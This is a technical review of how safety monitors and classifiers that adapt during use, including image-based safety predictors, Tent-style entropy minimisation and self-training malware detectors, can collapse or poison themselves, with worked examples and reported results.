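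Adaptation is worthwhile only if the evaluator receives shifted images often enough. Based on the figures for normal and shifted images, it lowers the racing car's overall miss rate if more than about 0.4% of unsafe images are shifted. The break-even share is about 5% for the donkey car and 14% for the cart pole. Adaptation made little difference on the mixed cart-pole set, which suggests that the cart pole's true break-even share is higher than 14%.

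A monitor can also reduce its misses just by flagging more. That doesn't fully explain the improvement here, because F1 rose on every shifted and mixed set, and it would have fallen to zero if the evaluator had flagged everything. But the false-alarm rate implied by the figures depends on how many images were safe. If half of the shifted racing-car images were safe, the rate was about 28% before adaptation and 26% after. If only 35% were safe, it rose from about 7% to 22%. If half of the normal racing-car images were safe, it rose from about 0.5% to 5%, which would be a nuisance in a car that brakes at every flag.

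The researchers tested another evaluator that reads a compressed code for each image instead of its pixels. Without adaptation, it had a lower miss rate than the adapted evaluator on the mixed cart-pole set (7.69%) and a marginally lower one on the mixed donkey-car set (5.32%). None of the three evaluators averaged the scores of the altered copies without changing any weights, so the experiment does not show how much the gradient step contributed. Zhang and colleagues did make that comparison. On CIFAR-10-C, which contains small photographs with added noise, blur and weather effects, plain averaging cut the error from 22.5% to 19.9%, and MEMO cut it to 19.6%. On the larger ImageNet-C, plain averaging made a standard network slightly worse while MEMO improved it, although much of that gain came from adjusting the batch-normalisation statistics.

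These results concern the evaluator alone. The hand labels presumably describe what each forecast shows, so "safe" counts as correct when the forecast shows the car on the track, even if the real car leaves it. The complete predictors, which also depend on the forecast's accuracy, did much worse at long range. Those that forecast before evaluating safety missed 34% to 36% of unsafe racing-car states 180 steps ahead.

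MEMO is also slow for use in a moving car, which has little time to process each image. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a graphics processor, it took almost a second per image with 64 copies and about a tenth of a second with four. With 64 copies, most of the time went into making them one after another, so a faster implementation is possible.

### Alterations that keep the label

The racing car was a favourable case because the rule for what counts as unsafe had not changed and the shift was mostly visual distortion. Smearing the image, for example, does not change whether the car is off the track. The altered copies also kept the same label. Changing the contrast or the number of colour levels moves nothing, and shifting or rotating the whole image moves the car and the track together, since the view from above includes both. Each copy therefore shows the same situation, and errors caused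 by the distortion can partly cancel out.

Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that all versions of an image "have the same underlying label". For a camera mounted on a car, a sideways shift can break this assumption. Engineers at NVIDIA used such shifts when training a network to steer. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) says the transformed images show what the camera might record if the vehicle had drifted from the centre of the road. The engineers therefore replaced the steering command for each transformed image with one that would bring the car back to the desired position within two seconds, according to *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016).

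Suppose a donkey car has a wheel 2 centimetres over the left edge of its lane, and the evaluator correctly gives this image a 0.60 probability of being unsafe. One altered copy makes the car appear 6 centimetres further left. The other three make it appear 4, 7 and 9 centimetres further right, back inside the lane.

| Apparent position | Correct label for the copy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cm over the line | unsafe | 0.95 |
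| 2 cm inside | safe | 0.35 |
| 5 cm inside | safe | 0.15 |
| 7 cm inside | safe | 0.05 |

The evaluator has classified every copy correctly. But the average is 0.375, so the gradient step pushes towards "safe" and may take the original image below 0.5. If it does, the monitor loses a correct warning, even though the entropy falls and the predictions for the copies become more similar, as in a successful adaptation. A different random draw of shifts could have strengthened the warning instead. This error is most likely near the edge of the lane, where a warning is most useful.

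This could have happened in the actual experiments. The researchers altered images in seven ways: automatic contrast, equalisation of brightness levels, solarisation (which inverts bright pixels), posterisation (which reduces the number of colour levels), rotation, shear and translation. They say that these preserve an image's content, which is easy to accept for the first four. But translation can make a donkey car appear to have crossed its lane line, and rotating a cart-pole image by 5 degrees can make a pole that leans by 4 degrees appear to lean by 9. The rotation would cause errors in an evaluator that has learned to compare the pole with the edge of the image rather than with the cart's rail. This may be why the cart pole gained so little, but testing the idea would require repeating the experiment without the geometric alterations.

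*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same laboratory, used only image alterations that leave every object in place. It tested a physical DonkeyCar under darkness, blur, steering and throttle disturbances, and processing delays. The method averages predictions over the original image and eight copies with random changes in contrast, saturation and noise, without changing the predictor's weights. A separate network reconstructs each camera image, and the larger the reconstruction error, the closer a formula moves the predicted probability to 0.5.

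This correction reduced the average calibration error from 0.274 to 0.116. But it only moves probabilities towards 0.5, never past it, so with a warning threshold of 0.5 it cannot turn a miss into a warning. It also could not make up for the visual information lost in darkness. The unadjusted predictor's AUROC was 0.944 in normal conditions and 0.676 in darkness, where its longest-range predictions were little better than guesses (0.547). Better calibration still provides a basis for slowing the car when a prediction is uncertain.

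### A guarantee for a different predictor

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin also give a statistical guarantee for their predicted probabilities, using conformal prediction, which turns errors on labelled data into a bound on future errors. They sort labelled examples by predicted chance of safety into bins of equal size. They then draw many random samples from each bin and record, for each sample, the difference between the average prediction and the share of cases that were safe. The bin's bound is a value that about 95% of these differences do not exceed. If the bound is 0.09, a prediction of 0.80 becomes an interval from 0.71 to 0.89.

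In the study's tests, the bounds held for 96.2% of samples for the racing car, 96.1% for the cart pole and 98.5% for the donkey car. Those tests used a different predictor from the adapted evaluator, one that predicted a probability 18 steps ahead directly from camera images, without producing a forecast image or using MEMO. The study therefore showed fewer misses after a shift in one system and bounds that hold in another.

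The proof does not connect them either. It assumes that the labelled examples and the new cases come from the same distribution, which is false whenever adaptation is needed. It also bounds only calibration error, the average error in a group of cases with similar predictions, and does not limit the miss rate. If the weights reset after every image, an engineer could treat "adapt, then predict" as one fixed procedure and compute bounds for it. But this would require labelled forecasts like those the monitor will judge, and adaptation was supposed to avoid that labelling.

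A safety monitor's guarantee can survive a change of domain if its predictions can soon be checked against what happened. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that predicts how close a simulated car will come to an obstacle over the next five steps. After those steps, the monitor compares its prediction with the actual distance and widens its safety margin if the prediction was too optimistic. With the paper's settings and a target error rate of 10%, the guarantee limits the rate of such errors to 20.5% over 200 steps and about 11% over 2,000, however the inputs change. The monitor needs exact positions for the car and every obstacle, which a simulator provides. On the physical DonkeyCar, the safety labels came from an overhead camera that is not available when the car is in use.

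## Image classifiers that adapt during use and can collapse unnoticed

MEMO, the method in the racing-car study, adapts to one image and can then discard the change. Continuous test-time adaptation keeps each change and builds on it, so a classifier can keep adjusting as fog thickens or a laboratory switches to a new scanner. But mistakes can also accumulate, and sometimes the classifier ends up giving almost every input the same label, which researchers call model collapse. If a safety monitor collapses to the label "safe", it stops flagging anything, and its users may think that nothing dangerous is happening.

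Most of the evidence comes from ordinary image classifiers. A common test is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of distortion, each at five levels of severity, to photographs from 1,000 classes.

### How Tent updates a classifier

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced the method on which much later work builds. Its name is short for "test entropy". Tent changes only a network's normalisation layers, which turn each feature *x* into

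*γ*(*x* − *μ*)/*σ* + *β*

Here *μ* and *σ* are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and *γ* and *β* are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. For each batch of images, Tent does the following:

1. It recomputes *μ* and *σ* from the batch.
2. It classifies the batch with the current *γ* and *β*. Users receive these predictions.
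3. It calculates the average entropy of the predictions and moves every *γ* and *β* a small step in the direction that lowers it.
4. It uses the new values for the next batch.

All other weights stay as they were, including those of the final layer, which draws the boundaries between classes.

In the original experiments, Tent had an average error of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with 49.9% for a method that only recomputed *μ* and *σ*. But Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% on the shift from MNIST digits to SVHN house numbers.

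### How entropy can fall while misses rise

Wang and colleagues recognised that the entropy of a single prediction can be minimised trivially by giving the most probable class a probability of 1. They therefore optimise over a batch, using parameters that all its images share. But entropy also falls close to zero if the model confidently gives every image in the batch the same label.

An invented example shows how a classifier can collapse. A tumour detector with a threshold of 0.5 scores two healthy and two cancerous tissue images. For simplicity, suppose Tent can only add the same amount to every image's log-odds, which are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a score *p*.

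| Image | Score at the start | Log-odds raised by 1 | Log-odds lowered by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy A | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Healthy B | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Tumour A | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Tumour B | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Average entropy (bits) | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

At first, the detector misses one tumour. Raising the log-odds by 1 would make every verdict correct, but it would also increase the entropy. Tent lowers the log-odds instead, because the combined entropy gradient from the three images that lean towards "healthy" outweighs the gradient from the one that leans towards "tumour". It continues until the detector misses both tumours, and the entropy falls throughout. A real network has many scales and shifts, so Tent may instead find a change that separates the classes, but minimising entropy does not require this.

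*CAMA* (2026) proves more generally that if every input in a batch has the same top class, the average probability of that class is at least e<sup>−*H*</sup>, where *H* is the average entropy in natural units. An average entropy of 0.1 therefore implies an average probability of at least 90%. Lowering the entropy of an input's class scores also widens the top class's lead, so once a whole batch is assigned to one class, entropy minimisation reinforces that assignment.

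Real tumour detectors have collapsed in this way. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on breast-tissue images from one hospital and adapted it to others, where about half the images showed tumours. At one hospital, the network labelled 37% of images "tumour" before adaptation and 48% afterwards, close to the true share. At another, it labelled 15% "tumour" before and 0% afterwards, so it missed nearly every tumour.

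Nielen and colleagues trace the collapse to a skew that exists before adaptation starts. A different stain or scanner moves the features of many tumours across the boundary into the healthy cluster. Tent cannot move the boundary, so it tightens the merged cluster. In the same study, the true share of geysers in a set of foggy photographs was 0.2%, but a network labelled 25.5% of them "geyser" before adaptation and 99.3% afterwards. A large skew at the start is a warning sign, but recognising it requires some idea of the true class shares. Someone who moves a monitor to a new setting often does not know what share of cases there are unsafe.

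### Learning rates, long streams and class order

A high learning rate, which makes each update larger, can cause collapse within a few steps. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) ran Tent on mildly distorted photographs with a learning rate of 0.1, 400 times the value Wang and colleagues used on ImageNet. The network soon assigned every image to the same class. With a suitable rate, its predictions stayed diverse.

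With smaller steps, collapse can take much longer. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built streams of 7.5 million images in which one distortion gradually gives way to another. On the easiest streams, the network was 34.1% accurate without adaptation and 3.9% accurate with Tent. Seven published methods ended up less accurate than the unadapted network. One of them, ETA, had looked stable at 43.8% accuracy on an earlier benchmark a tenth as long, but fell to 1.1% on the new streams of medium difficulty. A short trial before deployment could therefore miss collapse.

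The order in which classes arrive matters because each update depends on the latest batch. Researchers often shuffle their test images, but a real camera may record one kind of scene for hours. Skewed order is normal for a safety monitor, which may process a long run of safe cases and then a cluster of unsafe ones. Nielen and colleagues' comparison of remedies shows that the effect of skewed order on accuracy varies greatly between methods.

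### Overconfidence

Entropy also falls if the network scales up all its class scores. *ZeroSiam* (2025) lists this as a shortcut, along with pushing every prediction towards one class. Doubling the log-odds squares the odds, so a probability of 0.80 (four to one) becomes 0.94 (sixteen to one), and 0.20 becomes 0.06. This does not change AUROC or classifications at a threshold of 0.5, but a cautious monitor that flags everything above 0.10 would no longer flag the second case.

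*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured this overconfidence using expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The error tripled while Tent adapted to small CIFAR-10-C photographs with Gaussian noise, and it rose steadily even though the type of noise never changed.

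A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all class scores by a constant fitted on labelled source data. Tent's calibration error after this correction was still 22.7% on CIFAR-10-C and 23.9% on ImageNet-C. Nam and colleagues instead make 20 versions of each image's features, each with a different visual style, and use the share that the model classifies the same way as the original as the confidence. This reduced the errors to 6.4% and 10.0%.

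A collapsed network would easily pass such a consistency check because it assigns every image to the same class. The method therefore also distorts the content of the features and lowers the confidence if the predicted class stays the same. Even with better calibration, the adapted network classified only 36.3% of ImageNet-C images correctly.

Adaptation can improve calibration. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) presents EATA-C, a method that trains for consistent predictions. EATA-C reduced calibration error from 7.5% to 3.3% and raised accuracy from 39.8% to 65.9%.

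### Resets, filters and anchors

The simplest remedy is to restore the original weights at regular intervals. Press and colleagues' method, RDumb, does this every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. It was 38.9% accurate on the streams of medium difficulty, compared with 17.3% for the unadapted network and 1.4% for Tent.

Recent methods choose when to reset. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) resets the network when its predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than they have been on average. It resets the layers nearest the output first, which preserves some of what the network has learned. On the hardest streams, the full method achieved a 44% relative improvement over the best earlier result, which is probably only a few percentage points, since RDumb's accuracy there was 9.6%. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) uses two measures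 of drift to trigger resets, and gained two to three percentage points over RDumb on the medium streams.

These triggers may work less well for a monitor that rarely flags anything. If its flag rate falls from 1% to zero, its predictions hardly become more concentrated, even though it now misses everything. A reset also only restores the original monitor, which engineers adapted because they doubted it was good enough.

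Anchoring adds a penalty for moving weights away from their original values. On the medium streams, Press and colleagues measured 1.1% accuracy for ETA and 35.4% for EATA, which is ETA with this penalty. But with a vision transformer, a different type of network, EATA reached 38.5% on these streams, below the 42.0% the transformer scored without adaptation.

Filtering leaves out images that might produce harmful updates. SAR, which *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) describes and extends, ignores images whose predictions have high entropy and favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on the entropy. But a filter based on entropy still admits images that the network misclassifies confidently.

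Nielen and colleagues propose a remedy called DSBR, which divides each image's entropy by its predicted class's share of recent predictions. If a network labels 85% of images "healthy" and 15% "tumour", each predicted tumour counts almost six times as much as each predicted healthy image. On the hospital images, DSBR raised average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on each class) from 87.4% to 96.5%, while Tent raised it only to 87.9%. Balanced accuracy fell to about 50% on many pairs of hospitals with Tent, but on no pair with DSBR.

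They also compared several remedies on the most severe ImageNet-C distortions. These are the percentage accuracies for a conventional network (ResNet-50). DeYO is another filtering method, and ROID averages the adapted weights with the original ones.

| Method | Standard test | One class dominates each batch | Mixed distortions | One image per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.4 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
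| Tent | 32.2 | 30.3 | 32.1 | 30.8 |
| SAR | 36.7 | 37.8 | 38.5 | 35.8 |
| ROID | 46.8 | 2.7 | 37.6 | 0.1 |
| DeYO | 44.1 | 44.1 | 39.4 | 43.9 |
| DSBR | 49.7 | 46.8 | 43.0 | 41.6 |

The remedies help, but an engineer could still choose the wrong one. ROID came second in the standard test but fell to 2.7% when one class dominated each batch. With a vision transformer, however, it scored 86.4% under the same skewed order, the best of any method. DSBR was more dependable, but it succeeded on hospital images where half the cases are tumours, which does not show how it would handle rare ones. If a monitor flags 1% of its inputs, DSBR would give each flagged input, including false alarms, 99 times the weight of each unflagged one.

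### Testing for rising error when labels arrive

None of these remedies measures whether the model is still accurate. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test for this, which needs some true labels after the model has made its predictions. Unlike an alarm that reacts to any input change, the test is meant to ignore changes that do little harm.

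The user chooses a loss, such as 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. The running risk is the average expected loss since monitoring began, which for this 0/1 loss is the running error rate. The user also sets a tolerance, for example five percentage points above the error on the source domain.

The test can only estimate the running risk, so it needs a margin for sampling error. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. Someone who recomputes it after every batch and stops the first time it indicates trouble has many chances of a false alarm. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals wide enough that, with a stated probability, all of them contain the true value. The user can check the intervals after every batch without increasing the overall chance of a mistake.

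The test computes an upper bound *U* on the source error from labelled source examples and, at each time *t*, a lower bound *L*<sub>*t*</sub> on the running error. It raises an alarm when

*L*<sub>*t*</sub> > *U* + tolerance

If the running error never exceeds the source error by more than the tolerance, the probability that the alarm ever sounds is at most the sum of the error probabilities allowed for the two bounds. This guarantee holds for any bounded loss and any shift, as long as the observations are independent.

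### Replacing the labels with uncertainty

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted the test to unlabelled data. They trained a second model on labelled source data to predict where the first model makes large errors, and counted how often it predicted a large error. Across many artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, about 2% of its alarms were false, but it detected only 48% of the harmful shifts. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been small.

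That test assumes a fixed model. Schirmer and colleagues extended it to models that keep adapting, and replaced the second model with the classifier's own uncertainty, defined as one minus its highest class probability. An input counts as uncertain if this value exceeds a threshold, and as confident otherwise. For any classifier,

error rate = uncertain share − uncertain-but-correct share + confident-but-wrong share

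Only the first term on the right can be measured without target labels. The test therefore relies on an assumption about the other two. On average over the target inputs so far, the uncertain-but-correct share must be no larger than the same share on the source plus the target's confident-but-wrong share. It follows that

running error ≥ uncertain share on the target − uncertain-but-correct share on the source

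Suppose 4% of source images are uncertain but correct, and 40% of the target images seen so far are uncertain. If the assumption holds, the running error is at least 36%. The test then subtracts margins for sampling error and compares the result with the alarm level.

Tent makes the model's predictions more confident, so the uncertainty threshold has to change as the model adapts. After each update, the method reruns the adapted model on the labelled source examples and picks the threshold that best separates the model's errors from its correct predictions.

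### How quickly the alarm sounded

Schirmer and colleagues used 1,000 labelled source examples and a total false-alarm budget of 20%, split into 17.5% for the bound on the target error and 2.5% for the bound on the source error. In most tests, the tolerance was five percentage points. By the paper's formula, the source bound *U* is about six points above the error measured on the 1,000 examples. With a five-point tolerance, the alarm therefore sounds only when the lower bound on the target error exceeds that measured error by about 11 points.

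They tested four adaptation methods (Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT) on three datasets. They used the ImageNet-C photographs with Gaussian noise. Yearbook contains American school portraits, and a network trained on those from 1930 to 1969 classifies the gender of pupils photographed from 1970 to 2013. FMoW-Time contains satellite images of 62 types of land use, with training data up to 2014 and test data from 2015 to 2017.

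With the most severe noise, the error was too high from the start, and the alarm sounded for every adaptation method in fewer than 25 steps of 32 images each, or fewer than 800 images. The alarm also detected the increase in error on Yearbook. It correctly did not sound on undistorted ImageNet photographs or on FMoW-Time, where the error rose but remained within the limit. When the noise grew gradually, the label-free bound stayed close to the one computed with labels. Amoukou and colleagues' bound, applied to the adapting models, was often too loose to trigger an alarm, and its stricter assumption failed in nearly every setting.

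The alarm also detected the collapse the researchers had induced with a high learning rate, shortly after the error rose. This is surprising because a collapsed model's confidence is a poor guide to its errors, but the repeated runs on labelled source examples may explain it. A network that gives the same label to images from 1,000 classes is wrong about almost all of them, so the best threshold on the source examples counts almost everything as uncertain. Collapse would be harder to detect in a two-class monitor that labels everything "safe", because it would still be right about every safe example.

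Uncertainty did not work as a signal for T3A and STAD, which adapt only a network's last layer. Both rescale the vectors that represent the classes, which makes uncertainty more similar across images. The bound became so loose that the alarm failed under severe noise. The distance from an image's features to the nearest class vector gave a tighter bound. The right signal therefore depends on the adaptation method. The researchers could compare signals because they had the true labels.

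### Why silence is not a certificate

The 20% budget limits the chance of a false alarm, but not the chance that the test misses real harm. Suppose that 4% of source images are uncertain but correct, as before, while on the target the adapted model is wrong half the time and almost always confident. If only 6% of target images are uncertain, the lower bound on the error is 2%. This bound is valid, because the true error is 50%, but it is too low to trigger an alarm. The assumption holds easily here because confident errors, which entropy minimisation tends to produce, are on the larger side of its inequality.

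Even an alarm with perfect labels can be slow, because the running error weights all past batches equally. If a model's error rate is 10% for 900 batches and then jumps to 60%, the running error takes another 254 batches, or more than 8,000 images at 32 per batch, to pass 21%, the level at which Schirmer and colleagues' alarm could sound. They acknowledge that the delays may be too long where late detection does much more harm than a false alarm.

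The overall error rate can also hide the errors that matter most. If 1% of a monitor's inputs are unsafe and it collapses to labelling every input "safe", it misses every unsafe input but has an error rate of only 1%. An error-rate alarm with a tolerance of five percentage points would correctly stay off. Tracking the miss rate, the share of unsafe inputs labelled "safe", would require labelled unsafe cases.

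The protection against false alarms also depends on the assumption. If fog makes a classifier less certain about images it still classifies correctly, the uncertain share might rise to 40% while the true error is 5%. The method would then estimate the error to be at least 36%. Schirmer and colleagues found that the assumption held in nearly all their tests. The exceptions were small violations early in some streams and a lasting one for an unadapted model under severe noise. But checking the assumption requires a labelled stream from the target domain, which could be used to measure the error directly.

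## Malware detectors retrained on their own guesses

Tent strengthens a classifier's predictions indirectly by lowering their entropy, while self-training does so directly by training the classifier on its own pseudo-labels. Malware detection is well suited to studying the long-term effects of self-training because researchers have dated files spanning several years.

A malware detector is a safety monitor that reads a program and flags it if it looks malicious. It goes out of date because criminals rewrite their programs to escape detection and release new families (groups of related malware). Safe apps change too, for example when a new version of Android adds functions. Malware researchers usually call all these changes concept drift, whichever probabilities have changed. True labels arrive slowly because an analyst must study each file or run it in a sandbox, an isolated system where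 it can do no harm.

### How DroidEvolver updated itself

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *DroidEvolver*, presented an Android malware detector that needed no human labels after its initial training. It looks at which functions of the Android system an app calls. Its verdicts come from a pool of five linear models, which start from the same labelled apps but use different learning algorithms. As Xu (2018) explains in *Advanced Malware Detection for Android Platform*, such models are less likely to go out of date at the same time. For each new app, DroidEvolver does the following:

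1. Each model scores the app.
2. For each model, the system calculates how similar the app is to those the model has already processed. If the similarity is low, the system treats the app as drifting and the model as ageing.
3. The system adds up the weighted scores of the models that are not ageing. The total gives the verdict, which is also the pseudo-label.
4. Each ageing model takes a small training step towards the pseudo-label. It can also add functions it has not met before to its list of features.

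Xu and colleagues trained the pool on 6,286 apps from 2011 and tested it on 57,539 apps from the next five years. They measured F1, this time with malware as the positive class, so the score combines the share of flags that are correct with the detection rate. DroidEvolver started with an F1 of 95.27% and lost about one percentage point a year. In the fifth year, its F1 was ten times that of MaMaDroid, an earlier detector.

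### A realistic share of malware

About 51% of the apps in that collection were malware, a far higher share than in normal use. In *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) retested DroidEvolver after correcting this and other biases. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) reports that DroidEvolver's performance dropped suddenly and severely. The cause was self-poisoning, in which a model trains on its own mistakes and becomes more confident in them.

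The share of malware affects both the test score and the quality of the pseudo-labels. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware and flags 5% of safe apps. If 50% of all apps are malware, its F1 is 95%, and 5% of the apps it labels "malware" are safe. If only 10% are malware, the same detector has an F1 of 79%, and 32% of the apps it labels "malware" are safe. A balanced test set therefore overstates the detector's performance and gives it cleaner labels to train on.

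Kan and colleagues also proposed an improved version, DroidEvolver++, but its performance still declined quickly when it learned only from pseudo-labels. *MORPH* (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024) later tested DroidEvolver++ on Android apps from 2020 and 2021. Its average F1 was 23.3%, which was 2.65 points lower than the same pool of models scored without the updates.

### How one missed family spreads

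An invented detector shows how the loop works. Like DroidEvolver's models, it is linear. It adds the weights of an app's features to get the log-odds that the app is malware, and it flags the app if the total is 0.5 or more. The weight for reading text messages is 0.4, and the weight for being a game is −1.4.

A known family of spyware reads text messages, which gives it log-odds of 0.4 and a score of 0.60, so the detector flags it. A new family hides the same spyware inside a working game. This lowers the log-odds by 1.4, to −1, and the score to 0.27, so the detector passes it.

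The first app from the new family enters training with the label "safe". In logistic regression, a training step on a safe example lowers the weight of every feature present by the score times the step size. With a step size of 1, which is unrealistically large but shows the effect quickly, both weights fall by 0.27. The next app from the family then scores 0.18 and is also labeled "safe" for training.

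| Updates on the new family | Score of the new family | Score of the known family |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

After three updates, the detector's confidence that the new family is safe has risen from 73% to 90%. It has also started to miss the known family. If an analyst had correctly labelled the first app as malware, both weights would have risen by 0.73, and the next app from the new family would have scored 0.61.

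A pool of models prevents this only if enough of them recognise the new family. DroidEvolver's five models were all linear and had learned from the same apps, so they could easily share a mistake. When they do, each update moves the ageing models closer to the pool's wrong verdict, and the growing agreement could look like a sign that the detector is working well. An attacker might start this loop by releasing apps designed to enter training with the wrong label. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi call defence against such targeted poisoning an open challenge.

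### Stricter rules for safe files

Later methods are designed to keep wrong labels out of training. MORPH retrains a neural network every month on equal numbers of pseudo-labelled files and files with true labels from the original training set. The true labels limit how far the network can drift.

MORPH also chooses pseudo-labels differently for the two classes. Malware writers try to make their programs look harmless, so an outdated detector mostly errs by labeling malware as safe. Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues infer that a "malware" verdict is probably right even at low confidence, but that a low-confidence "safe" verdict is suspect. MORPH therefore selects its malware pseudo-labels at random from files that score above 0.6, and adds an equal number of the files it is most confident are safe.

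The first half of this reasoning is weaker when malware is rare. ADAPT's developers tested a neural network on similar Android data, which had about 24 safe apps for each malicious one. The network flagged only 0.57% of the safe apps, but it missed 70% of the malware. By those figures, roughly a third of its flags were false.

MORPH's average F1 on the Android apps was 53.8%, far above DroidEvolver++'s. Compared with the same network without updates, it raised F1 by about 4% and cut the miss rate by about 15%. Slight self-poisoning still occurred towards the end of the test. Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues point out that the method can learn a new malware family only if it labels at least some of its members correctly, and that only human labels can help if it labels them all benign.

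ADAPT lets the two thresholds change over time. Each month, the new threshold for a class is

*λ* × (average confidence in that class's predictions) + (1 − *λ*) × (old threshold)

If the malware threshold is 0.70, the average confidence is 0.80 and *λ* is 0.25, the new threshold is 0.725. On one Android dataset, the best base thresholds were 0.63 to 0.70 for malware and 0.96 to 0.98 for safe files. With these thresholds, the invented detector would leave the new family out of training, because it is only 73% confident that the first app is safe. It would still miss the family, but retraining would not reinforce the mistake. If a family scored 0.01 from the start, the detector would still label it safe and train on it.

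ADAPT also trains on altered copies of files. It replaces some of a file's features with values from other files of the same class, and keeps the copy only if the current model still gives it the same label. Another technique, mixup, makes the model less overconfident by training it on blends of two files, with their labels blended in the same proportion. Neither technique corrects a confident mistake, because the model that made the mistake also checks the copies.

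### What ADAPT gained

Alam, Piplai and Rastogi tested ADAPT on five datasets. Drebin contains Android apps from 2019 to 2021, and APIGraph contains Android apps from 2012 to 2018. BODMAS and EMBER contain Windows programs, and the fifth dataset contains PDF documents. The table gives F1 followed by the miss rate, both in percent. The base model here is XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

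| Dataset | DroidEvolver++ | XGBoost, never updated | XGBoost with ADAPT | XGBoost retrained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 34.7 / 47.1 | 44.9 / 65.6 | 57.1 / 56.6 | 68.3 / 41.2 |
| APIGraph | 42.3 / 65.6 | 66.5 / 42.7 | 73.2 / 22.2 | 85.5 / 17.6 |
| BODMAS | 90.8 / 1.8 | 99.2 / 1.2 | 99.6 / 0.6 | 99.6 / 0.6 |
| EMBER | 76.9 / 22.8 | 92.3 / 11.4 | 93.5 / 8.7 | 93.1 / 10.1 |
| PDF | 60.8 / 0.3 | 97.9 / 3.2 | 98.6 / 2.0 | 99.2 / 1.0 |

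ADAPT raised F1 and lowered the miss rate on every dataset, and the largest gains came where the detector without retraining had degraded most. But on Drebin, ADAPT still missed more than half of the malware, a miss rate few people would accept in a safety monitor.

On APIGraph, ADAPT nearly halved the miss rate but raised the false-alarm rate from 0.97% to 2.26%. An average month in that test had about 210 malicious apps and 2,650 safe ones, so ADAPT caught roughly 43 more malicious apps a month and raised 34 more false alarms. That may be a good trade, but nobody chose to change the operating point. The change came partly from the low threshold for malware, which let safe apps into the training data labeled as malware, especially after the fourth year.

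Self-poisoning can also make a monitor flag almost everything. On EMBER, a self-trained adaptive random forest flagged 91.8% of safe files. Its F1 was still 69.7%, because more than half of the files were malware.

ADAPT depends on keeping the original labelled files. When Alam, Piplai and Rastogi removed them after the first round of training, ADAPT still did slightly better than the fixed detector over the first 18 months of APIGraph. Over a longer period, its average F1 was 61.2%, compared with 66.5% for the fixed detector over the whole test. A company that deletes its training data for privacy reasons might therefore get better results from a fixed detector than from years of self-training.

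The choice of dataset also affects results. *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) found "striking discrepancies" in detection performance between two Android datasets that cover the same period.

### A theorem about gradual change

ADAPT's theoretical support comes from a theorem by Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) on self-training under gradual change. Suppose the data shift only a little between updates, the share of malware stays the same, and some good classifier exists at every stage. The theorem then limits the loss, which is at least as large as the error rate, after *T* updates. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the limit is

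*β*<sup>*T*+1</sup> × (initial loss), with *β* = 2/(1 − *ρR*)

Here *ρ* measures how far the data move between updates, and *R* caps the size of the model's weights. The product *ρR* lies between 0 and 1, so *β* is at least 2, and the limit on the loss at least doubles with every update. For a detector with an initial loss of 0.1%, the limit exceeds 100% after nine monthly updates. The theorem explains why small steps can work where one large jump fails, but it gives no useful guarantee for a detector that updates itself for years. The sudden appearance of a new malware family also violates the theorem's assumptions.

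### Learning features from unlabelled files

In MORPH and ADAPT, unlabelled files affect training only after the existing model has labelled them. *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025), a three-stage Windows malware detector, also uses unlabelled files to learn the features on which its pseudo-labels are based.

The first stage turns each program into a small greyscale image, with one pixel value per byte before resizing, and trains a network on old labelled files and new unlabelled ones together. The network represents each file in two parts, one shared across domains and one domain-specific. Adversarial alignment makes the shared parts of old and new files hard to tell apart. A decoder must also be able to rebuild the image from both parts, and a penalty limits how much information the domain-specific part can carry. Most of the information therefore has to go into the shared part, which makes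 it harder for alignment to discard details that distinguish malware in the new files. Alignment can still match new malware with old benign files, or the reverse, because rebuilding an image doesn't require labels.

The second stage filters the pseudo-labels, keeping a file only if the network is at least 95% confident and the file's features are not unusual for its predicted class. The best filter kept 61% of files, and label accuracy rose from 79.8% before filtering to 88.2% after. The third stage trains a new classifier on the old labels and the filtered pseudo-labels. The most successful version of this classifier uses a graph of the possible paths through a program's instructions instead of a picture.

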